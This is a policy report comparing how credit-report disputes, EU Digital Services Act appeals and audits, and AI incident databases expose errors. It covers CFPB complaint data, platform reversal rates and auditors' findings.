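In 2021 the CFPB published data on disputes over loans and credit cards opened between 2012 and 2019. In majority white neighborhoods, 0.8 percent of auto loans had a dispute on record, compared with 2.8 percent in majority Black neighborhoods. The CFPB found a similar pattern for most other kinds of credit. Disputes were also more common among younger people and people with low credit scores. These figures are shares of accounts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 26 percent of people who alleged an error in the FTC's study.

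Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, treated the gap in dispute rates as a sign of more errors in the reports of Black and Hispanic families. That's plausible, but the data count disputes rather than errors. People with low scores have more reason to look for mistakes, because lenders refuse them more often, and they are also likely customers for companies that charge to file disputes. For auto loans, a greater willingness to dispute errors could explain the whole gap only if people in majority Black neighborhoods were three and a half times as likely to dispute a given error.

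If social position discourages people in poorer neighborhoods from making claims, as Felstiner and colleagues suspected, the gap in errors is larger than the gap in disputes. Finding out would require a study like the FTC's, with random samples from each kind of neighborhood.

### What happened when federal supervision receded

A consumer can do everything the law requires to dispute an error and still not get it corrected. ProPublica (2026) describes Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because the bureaus listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan in her file. She disputed the entry twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that the debt was hers. In December 2025 she sent a letter in which the loan's account manager stated that she wasn't responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that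 it didn't believe the dispute had come from her. She sued all three bureaus the following month.

Credit bureaus have little time to review each dispute carefully. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to handle disputes over 38 million entries. If each worked 2,000 hours that year and software did none of the work, they would have had about half a minute per entry. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff but won't say how many.

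Lawsuits and regulators can make rejecting a valid dispute more expensive than investigating it. Until 2025, much of that pressure came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). That February, the Trump administration installed Russell Vought as its acting director. He ordered a halt to nearly all of the agency's work, froze its investigations and tried to dismiss most of its staff. ProPublica then compared how often each credit bureau reported to the CFPB that it had closed a complaint with "relief", which for credit reports usually means a change to the file.

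| Bureau | Position with the CFPB | Share of complaints closed with relief |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Under a consent order since January 2025, with five years of compliance duties | Mostly kept pace with the growing number of complaints |
| TransUnion | The CFPB had approved a similar action in July 2024 but never brought it | Began to plunge in summer 2025 and had roughly halved by October |
| Experian | The CFPB sued in January 2025 and was still pursuing the case in March 2026 | Fell from nearly 20 percent in 2024 to under 1 percent in 2025 |

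Two bureaus probably relaxed when supervision did, while the third had an order to obey. An earlier change fits this explanation. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), all three bureaus began in 2021 to answer most complaints with an administrative response, which sends a complaint back without dealing with its substance. In 2022, when the CFPB publicly criticized their performance, all three went back to addressing most complaints. Under the Biden administration, relief rates rose to about ten times their 2020 level. The share of complainants with real errors is unlikely to have risen tenfold in a few years, so the relief rate probably depends more on how bureaus treat complaints than on how accurate their files are.

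The bureaus and the CFPB say instead that credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, have flooded the system with complaints about accurate information. TransUnion says it now redirects poorly documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel. The CFPB adds that the bureaus used different definitions of "relief", and that the three together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024.

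That total is compatible with ProPublica's findings. If Experian gave relief in under 1 percent of its cases, Equifax and TransUnion must account for nearly all of the 2.1 million. The number of complaints ending in relief also grew by about 60 percent while complaints of all kinds to the CFPB roughly doubled, so the average complainant's chances of relief probably fell.

An increase in unfounded complaints could explain the fall in TransUnion's relief rate, because the rate would halve if complaints doubled and none of the additional ones deserved relief. It can't explain Experian's fall. In 2025 the CFPB received almost three times as many credit reporting complaints per month as in the previous two years. If Experian's complaints had tripled and every additional one had been baseless, its relief rate would have dropped from 20 percent to about 7 percent, but it fell below 1 percent. Experian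 must have changed how it decided complaints or how it labeled its decisions.

There are signs of relabeling. The CFPB reported in December 2025 that Experian was using more administrative responses. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and one nationwide bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, made more than 90 percent of these returns. The CFPB also found that when companies chose the wrong response category, they most often chose "explanation" even though the consumer had received relief. Some people may therefore have had their files corrected without being counted in the relief figures.

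Experian's lawsuit also complicates the supervision explanation. The law firm Goodwin reports that the CFPB accused Experian of failing to tell furnishers about disputed information in more than 2 million cases, and that the agency's new leadership kept this case going while dropping six others. Experian thus had as much reason as anyone to look diligent, yet its relief rate fell furthest. Perhaps a company takes an order with specific duties more seriously than a lawsuit it hopes to win. Under its order, Equifax had agreed not to rely on faulty information from furnishers or automatically dismiss repeated disputes. But the order didn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB, and with only one bureau under an order and one facing a lawsuit, we can't separate the order's effect from whatever else distinguishes Equifax.

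The comparison shows that a person's chance of reported relief depended heavily on which bureau she complained about, and that this chance could fall sharply within a year. It moderately supports the view that supervision made the difference. It can't show how many valid disputes the bureaus rejected, because nobody independently checked the disputed entries.

The CFPB's complaint form lets a person complain about up to four companies in one session, so researchers could better compare the bureaus by looking at people who complained to all three about the same account. ProPublica found one such case, a Texan who reported a fraudulent account and got relief only from Equifax. A few thousand matched cases would rule out the possibility that Equifax received better-founded complaints. Researchers would still have to verify a sample of the accounts, because a bureau can also raise its relief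 rate by deleting accurate entries.

### Too many complaints to review

The CFPB received about 352,000 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 5.8 million concerned credit reports or similar records, such as background checks. There are more complaints than people with problems, because one misreported loan can lead to separate complaints about the company that reported it and each of the three credit bureaus. But people could already file several complaints about one error in 2019, so this doesn't explain the growth.

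The CFPB blames credit repair firms, social media influencers who encourage their followers to complain, and AI tools that can file complaints for people. It hasn't established how many of the complaints are unfounded. Experian has told the agency that the vast majority of recent complaints are illegitimate, but Experian isn't neutral, since it has also argued that it shouldn't have to answer individual complaints at all.

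AI tools have made filing a complaint almost effortless, so each complaint is weaker evidence of an error. But the tools also help people with real errors who write poorly or have little time, and their complaints can be hard to tell apart from the rest. Goodwin notes that the bureaus' software has rejected batches of complaints that share common phrases, so it could also reject letters that people asked ChatGPT to draft. Both the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods of spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate complaints. The bureaus also use templates, and the CFPB found that they had sent some near-identical replies to different consumers more than 1,000 times.

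Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 complaints are baseless, and that such a filter rejects 90 percent of those but also 20 percent of the genuine ones. The bureau's staff then have 310 complaints to read instead of 1,000, of which 240 are genuine, and they can spend more than three times as long on each. But they never read the complaints of 60 people with real errors. Whether the filter helps depends on how well the staff use the extra time and whether those 60 people can appeal.

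The CFPB has chosen to make complaining harder. Early in 2026, a week after a letter from the bureaus' trade association, it added three notices that people must click through before filing, warning that a bureau may ignore the complaint if they haven't disputed the entry with it first. The CFPB described further changes in a June 24 statement, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). Users who create an account must verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and companies have a new manual for categorizing their responses. The agency is also considering a category that would let a bureau send back a complaint from someone who hadn't disputed the entry first.

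The manual should make future relief figures easier to compare. A category for returning complaints is riskier, because bureaus and consumers disagree about whether a dispute took place. From 2024 to mid-2025, about 90 percent of complainants with this kind of problem said they had already tried to fix it with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian's figure was close to the consumers' own. If the bureaus' records determined whether a consumer had disputed an error, Equifax could return more than 60 percent of these complaints and TransUnion about 70 percent. A dispute like Sheppard's, which TransUnion attributed to somebody else, might not count.

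In August 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing complainants' written accounts. It argued, correctly, that they are one-sided, unverified and unrepresentative. That makes them a poor basis for calculating error rates, but reporters and auditors don't need a representative sample to find problems worth investigating. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes repeatedly using the accounts this way. Publication may also have put pressure on companies. Mike Litt of the consumer group PIRG, in a statement published by the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026), argued that companies fix problems "precisely because complaints are made public". The CFPB will keep collecting complaints and sharing them with other agencies, so regulators can still search them for patterns.

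Consumer protection lawsuits in US federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of disputes over credit reports, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. A lawsuit can force a bureau to examine the evidence, but it is a slow and expensive way to get one entry deleted.

### Errors that nobody disputes

Even an ideal dispute process would leave some errors in place, such as those in the consumer's favor, which consumers have little reason to dispute. If a bureau omits a default from an applicant's file, the lender may not discover the mistake until the applicant stops paying, and even then may not connect the two. Corrections therefore remove mostly the errors that hurt consumers. The FTC's study has the same bias because it relied on people to dispute errors in their own files.

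Missing information can also hurt consumers. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that his mortgage history had disappeared from his file after ten years of payments. Lenders then said he didn't have enough years of credit, and the bureaus refused to restore the record. Abdul-Bey knew the record had existed, but a tenant whose landlord has never reported her rent payments has no wrong entry to dispute. The FTC treats such gaps as a question of completeness rather than accuracy, and furnishers don't have to fill them because reporting is voluntary.

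Other errors are in files that no lender has seen yet, and the Supreme Court has made these errors harder to contest. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion report listed his name as a possible match with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. When Ramirez requested his file, TransUnion left the alert out of the copy it sent him and mentioned it only in a separate letter.

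Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. But in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to potential creditors could seek damages in federal court for its failure to use reasonable procedures. The majority compared the other 6,332 people to the subject of a defamatory letter that its author keeps in a desk drawer.

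Under the ruling, the 6,332 consumers can bring a federal claim for damages only after the error has reached someone who might act on it, and by then they may already have lost the car, the apartment or the loan. An auditor could have found many of the false matches before any car dealer saw them by comparing birth dates as well as names.

Disputes also don't help with mistakes in calculating a score, such as Equifax's coding error in 2022. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" on a server that was producing real scores. Equifax could probably have caught the error by comparing scores for the same files before and after the change.

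Equifax later paid $725,000 to settle with New York, where the error lowered the scores of more than 75,000 people, and agreed to pay consumers $100 million to settle a class action, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. If the consumers' lawyers are right that the error wrongly lowered about 4 million people's scores, the class action settlement comes to about $25 per person before legal fees.

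Disputes can't correct bias in a lender's model either, since every entry in the applicant's file may be accurate. Finding that bias requires comparing groups of applicants, and in 2026 the US government gave lenders less reason to do so. For decades, federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognized liability for disparate impact, even without intent to discriminate. In April the CFPB issued a rule stating that the Act provides no such liability, and it took effect on July 21.

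The CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). There will seldom be such evidence when a model learned its bias from old repayment data.

Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits against the rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in May, include companies that help lenders detect bias in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). These companies know the problem well, but they also stand to lose business if lenders stop testing. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while it decides, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will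 continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

Lenders still have some legal reasons to test their models. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises them not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, since they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict rules against discrimination, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. But the Fair Housing Act won't help a student refused by a lender like Earnest, so her protection against unintended bias now depends largely on the state she lives in.

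## What appeals and audits of the same online platforms found

US law leaves most credit-report errors for consumers to find, while the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses both appeals and audits on the same companies. People can challenge what an online platform does with their posts and accounts, and independent auditors examine the largest services every year. Appeals and audits have both produced published results on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and others, so we can compare the faults they find.

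### How the Act works

When TikTok removes someone's video, the Act requires it to send that person a statement of reasons that explains which law or rule the video broke, whether software played a part in the decision, and how to appeal. TikTok also sends a copy to a public database. Software alone handled 91 percent of the decisions TikTok sent there in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), so people who appeal against TikTok are usually contesting a decision made by software.

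She can appeal to TikTok for free, and so can someone who reported a video that TikTok then left up. Anyone dissatisfied with the answer can turn to an out-of-court body, an independent organization certified to settle such disputes. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine of these bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The platform pays for the procedure and must engage with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

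Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Each year they must assess and reduce the risks they pose, for instance to children or public health. They must also hire an auditor to check whether they comply with the Act. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which raises doubts about the auditor's independence. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes the safeguards. The auditor can't have sold the company other services in the past year, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't work for the same company for more than ten years in a row.

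The European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

These periodic audits cover live systems, so they are only indirect evidence about testing before release. The Act's closest equivalent to ex ante auditing is its requirement that companies assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that in at least three of the first audits, the auditors advised companies to write clearer policies on when to do this assessment. The auditors didn't say whether any particular feature should have had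 one.

### Appeals to the platform itself

Since the Digital Services Act began to apply, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that made them. The platforms reversed 30 percent, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99 percent of their moderation decisions on their own terms and conditions rather than on reports of illegal content. Most appeals are therefore about whether a platform applied its own rules correctly.

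More detailed figures are available for the second half of 2025, the first period covered by a common reporting template. Companies had previously used different formats and categories, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates the new reports. The largest services disclosed the outcomes of 45.3 million appeals and reversed the original decision at least in part in 39 percent of them. The reversal rate ranged from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search reported another 17.8 million appeals but no outcomes.

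Only a small fraction of moderation decisions are appealed. Trujillo and colleagues report how many actions each social media platform took on its own initiative to enforce its rules. These actions make up the great majority of moderation. Dividing the number of appeals by these totals gives the following rates.

| Platform | Actions, July–December 2025 | Appeals per 100 actions | Share of appeals reversed | Reversals per 100 actions |
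|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 259 million | 6.0 | 46% | 2.8 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 228 million | 6.7 | 36% | 2.4 |
| YouTube, including ads | 78 million | 9.0 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Snapchat | 20 million | 0.7 | 12% | 0.1 |

The match is rough because some appeals concern earlier decisions or content that the platform left up. But the last column is far below the reversal rate in every row.

Neither column gives the share of decisions that were wrong. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts and receive 20,000 appeals, of which 6,000 are justified. If their reviewers make no mistakes, both reverse 30 percent of the appealed removals. But suppose the first platform wrongly removed 20,000 posts and 30 percent of the people affected appealed, while the second wrongly removed 200,000 and only 3 percent appealed. Their appeal statistics are identical, although their error rates are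 2 percent and 20 percent. A random sample of removals, like the FTC's sample of credit reports, would show the difference.

The platforms also publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation, and these are hard to reconcile with the appeals. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6 percent, meaning that 2.4 percent of the content its software acted against broke no rule. At that rate, all 259 million actions would include about 6.2 million mistakes. Yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal, more than if every wronged user had appealed and won. Some of those reversals may concern human decisions or content left up. If those don't explain the gap, either the software makes more mistakes than TikTok reports or TikTok's reviewers restore a lot of content that broke the rules.

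YouTube's low reversal rate is also ambiguous. YouTube imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that large services gave users for filing manifestly unfounded complaints. Both figures could result from users filing many baseless appeals or from reviewers dismissing good appeals too quickly.

Even the number of actions is uncertain, because the platforms' reports and the public database are supposed to describe the same decisions but can give very different totals. TikTok reported 259 million actions, but its database entries add up to only 169 million. Using the lower total would raise its reversals from 2.8 to 4.2 per 100 actions. For user content, YouTube reported 30 million actions, while the database lists 170,000.

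### Appeals to an outside body

Very few people take a dispute beyond the platform. In the second half of 2025, out-of-court bodies received 14,989 disputes, about one for every 3,000 appeals that the platforms decided.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were within its remit and included enough information. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives these results for the decisions it had made by the end of that period.

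| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user, without review | 7,378 | 72% |

Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59 percent of the decisions it could review. When a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre issues a default decision without assessing whether the platform was right.

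Most default decisions concerned suspended accounts. To review a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 such disputes. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, even though the user has provided the details the platforms agreed would identify it. Other times they argue that the Act doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing possibly violating content, which Appeals Centre Europe says is wrong. A user can therefore win by default, after an average wait of 65 days, without getting her account back or learning why it was suspended.

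Default decisions also distort the overall figures. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, platforms lost 85.5 percent of the out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025. At Appeals Centre Europe, the figure would be 88 percent if default decisions counted as losses, so the 85.5 percent probably includes many of them. At User Rights, the Berlin body where Eder and Russo work, platforms lost 84 percent of all concluded cases but 72 percent of those with a substantive legal review.

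The 59 percent covers only cases in which someone was persistent enough to bring a dispute and the platform was willing and able to send the content, so even that figure doesn't measure how well platforms moderate. Appeals Centre Europe overturned only 35 percent of the fewer than 150 account suspensions it could review.

### Posts removed and posts left up

Appeals Centre Europe reviewed nearly 600 cases where platforms had removed a user's content, and disagreed with the platform in 52 percent of them. It also reviewed more than 2,100 cases where platforms had left reported content up, and disagreed in 63 percent. Different people bring the two kinds of dispute, so these rates don't show that platforms are more likely to miss harmful posts than to remove harmless ones.

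Someone whose post is removed should get a statement of reasons. She knows what she posted and has a personal interest in getting it back, even if the platform was right to remove it. For example, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples had been blurred to comply with its rules. Facebook restored the photo in March 2026 after Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the removal.

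When a platform fails to remove a post that breaks its rules, nobody is notified, so someone has to see the post, recognize the violation, report it, and persist if the platform does nothing. The people a hateful post attacks may never see it, and many of those who do see it may agree with it. A viewer deceived by a fake news video doesn't know to report it. In one dispute, someone had used AI to alter a newsreader's speech about Russian missiles, and the complaint came from a media development organization rather than from a viewer who had believed the video.

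Organizations therefore identify much of the disputed content that platforms leave up. Three civil society groups in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about such content, and Appeals Centre Europe sided with them in 68 percent. The rate for everyone else was about 58 percent, not far above the 52 percent for removed posts. These groups deliberately look for hate speech and know the platforms' rules. Their work resembles an audit more than a personal complaint, except that they have no access to the platforms' data and choose their own examples.

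Complaints also succeed more often on some subjects than on others. Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the person reporting in 70 percent of hate speech cases but in only 31 percent of misinformation cases. Users may be worse at recognizing misinformation, or platforms' rules may forbid less of it than users expect.

Measuring how much harmful content a platform misses requires checking a random sample of posts, including those nobody reported. The relevant measure is recall, the share of rule-breaking content that a system catches. Facebook reported a recall of 52 percent for its automated moderation and Instagram 73 percent, so by their own account the software missed 48 percent of rule-breaking content on Facebook and 27 percent on Instagram. X, formerly Twitter, reported 99 percent, and YouTube reported 0.15 percent for user content. Differences that large suggest that the companies don't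 calculate recall the same way.

### Whether appeals change policies

Users often win a dispute without the platform changing its decision. User Rights measured how often platforms ended up treating content as it had recommended. Eder and colleagues report that the rate was 65 percent overall, but almost 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta. In the disputes from the three civil society groups, Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its decisions. In the rest, the platforms rejected the decision or didn't respond.

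Evidence of broader changes is even weaker. Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could use out-of-court decisions to clarify rules, retrain moderators and adjust the thresholds at which software removes a post, but they give no example of a platform that has done so. Appeals Centre Europe describes recurring problems, such as platforms leaving up hate speech against Roma people, but doesn't report any policy changes as a result. Some changes may have gone unnoticed, since platforms often don't even say what they did about individual cases.

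The way Appeals Centre Europe reviews cases also limits its effect on policy. It checks whether the platform followed its own rules, with some reference to human rights, so it mostly finds cases where a platform misapplied them. Users who think the rule itself is unfair have less to gain from an appeal.

Regulators can still learn about patterns in the disputes. In March 2026, EU authorities invited Appeals Centre Europe to contribute to a report on systemic risks, and it sent examples from the three groups' disputes. The Act also lists carrying out such bodies' decisions as a way for large platforms to reduce their risks, so an auditor could ask a company why it had ignored hundreds of those decisions.

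### What the auditors concluded

Almost every large service has failed its audit, even though auditors have found that the services comply with most of their obligations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG itself audits some of the companies.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
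| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |

A pass is hard to get because the overall opinion covers about 80 obligations, and breaking any one of them means the company did not fully comply. If each obligation independently had a 6 percent chance of a negative rating, fewer than one service in a hundred would get no negative ratings. Real failures tend to cluster in certain companies, so a few more services pass than this calculation implies. In 2025 the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments.

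A negative overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how much went wrong. By Zornetta's count, the travel site Booking.com failed 17 of the 80 obligations that applied to it in 2024, while Google Search failed one of 34. X received a negative overall opinion in 2025 even though it had failed no individual obligation, because the Commission had so many open investigations into it. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, and their auditor gave no overall opinion.

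The published counts also conflict. Zornetta found failed obligations at eight of the 19 services in 2024, whereas KPMG's 84 percent means that 16 received a negative overall opinion. Some auditors had special categories for faults that a company fixed during the year, so Zornetta and KPMG may have classified the same findings differently. The fall in negative ratings from 11 to 6 percent is more informative because KPMG counted both years, but it could reflect gentler auditing as well as better compliance.

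The improvement did not extend to the steps people need to contest a decision. Someone who reports illegal content is entitled to hear promptly what the platform decided and how to challenge it. In 2025, 43 percent of the audits rated this obligation negatively, up from 15 percent the year before. Negative ratings for telling users the outcome of their appeals rose from 15 to 24 percent. Auditors also found that many templates for these messages didn't mention out-of-court bodies. By contrast, negative ratings for statements of reasons fell from 26 to 5 percent.

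### What the auditors left out

The auditors gave no opinion on some of the most important obligations. In 2024 the accounting firm EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG left out six of TikTok's, because the Commission was investigating the companies on those points. EY explained that the investigations might contain significant contrary evidence that it hadn't seen.

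Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that the Act makes no exception for matters under investigation, and that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about their liability if the Commission later contradicts them. They have some reason for caution, because EU rules require "reasonable assurance", a demanding standard under which an auditor must be able to affirm that a company complied. But FTI Consulting, which audited X that year, gave opinions despite an open investigation, so it was possible to give them. When auditors leave these matters out, their audits are least informative where a regulator already suspects a violation.

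Holznagel also found little sign of extensive testing. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content. An auditor could instead submit many reports and measure how the platform handles them, as happened under an earlier German law.

Auditors did especially little testing of recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos people see. In its YouTube audit, EY expressly gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms, explaining that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. Holznagel objects that these risks are a reason to test them.

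In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how the 2024 auditors checked compliance with a simple obligation to let users choose between the options a recommender system offers.

| Platform and auditor | What the auditor reported |
|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | It compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and found that the settings had an influence. It did not say how large. |
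| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Users could easily find and change the setting. |
| TikTok (KPMG) | It couldn't get enough evidence that the settings had worked properly throughout the period. |

Only the YouTube audit reported testing whether the setting had any effect. Solarova and colleagues add that TikTok received the worst rating, although the main difference was that its auditor was more open about what it couldn't verify. If admitting uncertainty leads to a worse rating, the ratings partly depend on how candid the auditor is.

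Large platforms must offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, but campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram users who chose this option didn't stay in it. EY didn't mention the problem. By 2025, auditors no longer gave any negative ratings for recommender systems. This is weak evidence that the recommendations became less harmful, because the obligations they were rating mostly cover what platforms disclose and which options they offer.

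Auditors often relied on the company's own definition of a legal term. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. The Act requires platforms to handle appeals in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. EY could therefore check whether Facebook met its deadline, but not whether the deadline was short enough. Advertisers may not use profiles to target people if the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that they are minors. Meta's auditors treated users' stated age as conclusive, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult.

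Publishing these definitions at least lets other people criticize them. Readers of the Facebook audit learned, for example, that the company starts to suspend users for repeatedly posting clearly illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then only for 24 hours.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and observe what the algorithm shows them. They cite a study whose TikTok accounts had never commented on anything. TikTok said it recommended 34 percent of the videos because the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor who only checked that explanations were available would have missed that these were false. However, results from simulated users depend on how the auditor sets up the accounts and may become outdated when the platform changes its system.

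Inconsistent audit methods make it hard to compare services or years. Wikipedia had no negative ratings in 2024 but the highest share of negative ratings of any service in 2025, although it kept the same auditor. Part of the increase may be due to how ratings were counted, because in 2025 its auditor rated whole articles of the Act, and KPMG treated a negative rating for an article as a negative rating for every obligation in it.

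### X changes its auditor

According to Albert, FTI's 2024 audit of X was the only first-round audit with negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data-related risks but never produced it.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the next audit it hired BDO, a member of an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation, and BDO withheld them. By Zornetta's count, X failed nine obligations in FTI's audit and none in BDO's the following year.

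Albert reads this as an attempt to escape scrutiny. The timing supports that reading but doesn't prove the motive. The Act allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU rules require them to. AliExpress, the only other one of the original 19 services to change auditors, went from KPMG to the stricter FTI. But FTI wasn't strict about everything. It found that X gave outside researchers the data access the law requires, while the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary conclusion.

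The public learned less about X's most disputed conduct from its second audit. In December 2025, shortly after the audit came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for poor advertising transparency and for misleading users with its verification badges, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes. BDO's approach would have excluded these matters because they had been under investigation since 2023.

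### Faults that only one channel found

Audits found failures that give users no decision to appeal. Platforms must alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, and auditors found delays and keyword lists that missed some threats. The person in danger has no way of knowing that a platform overlooked a warning. Children who reach pornography because nobody checked their age are also unlikely to complain. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the auditor FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Despite both ratings, Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy.

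The late and missing notices that the auditors found also help explain why appeals miss so much. As with New York's hiring law, people who receive no notice may not know they can challenge anything.

Disputes exposed bad decisions that a check of procedures can miss. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma people, migrants, gay people and religious minorities, and Appeals Centre Europe found that 84 percent of those it reviewed broke the platforms' rules. Most were in Slovak and had either gone undetected by automated filters or never been assessed. An auditor could have found this by testing moderation separately in each language, but would have needed people who could recognize hate speech in Slovak. Disputes also showed that Meta could rarely produce the post that led to a suspension. EY had reached no conclusion on two of Facebook's main obligations for handling appeals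 in 2024 because they were under investigation.

Neither appeals nor audits revealed a large gap in X's submissions to the public database. Platforms must send the database a statement of reasons whenever they restrict content, including when it breaks only their own rules. Trujillo and colleagues found that X has submitted statements only about illegal content since the database opened. In the second half of 2025, X reported almost 21 million actions under its own rules but sent the database no statements about them. A user who had received her own statement would have had no reason to check whether X had filed a copy. FTI, the most critical of the first auditors, rated X compliant with the submission requirement in 2024. Zornetta notes that few auditors systematically compared companies' reports with the database.

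## Which failures reach AI incident databases

Appeals and credit disputes exist only where a company has set up a procedure for them. No such procedure covers a phone scam with a cloned voice or a driverless car that blocks an ambulance, and few laws require anyone to report these events. Incident databases are the main public records of such failures. They draw mostly on news reports and give a rough idea of what goes wrong after AI systems are released.

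### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers, most of whom submit articles they happen to read. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four people, including Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, had submitted about half of the 657 incidents recorded by May 2024.

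*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. For each submission, editors ask whether the source describes a specific event, whether an AI system helped cause it, whether the harm was more than an inconvenience, and whether the evidence is adequate. An event doesn't count if it would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a factory robot starting to move dangerously is a near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and stops itself.

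AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also reviews submissions from anyone. Its scope is wider and includes disputes such as the one over Adobe's use of competitors' images to train its image generator.

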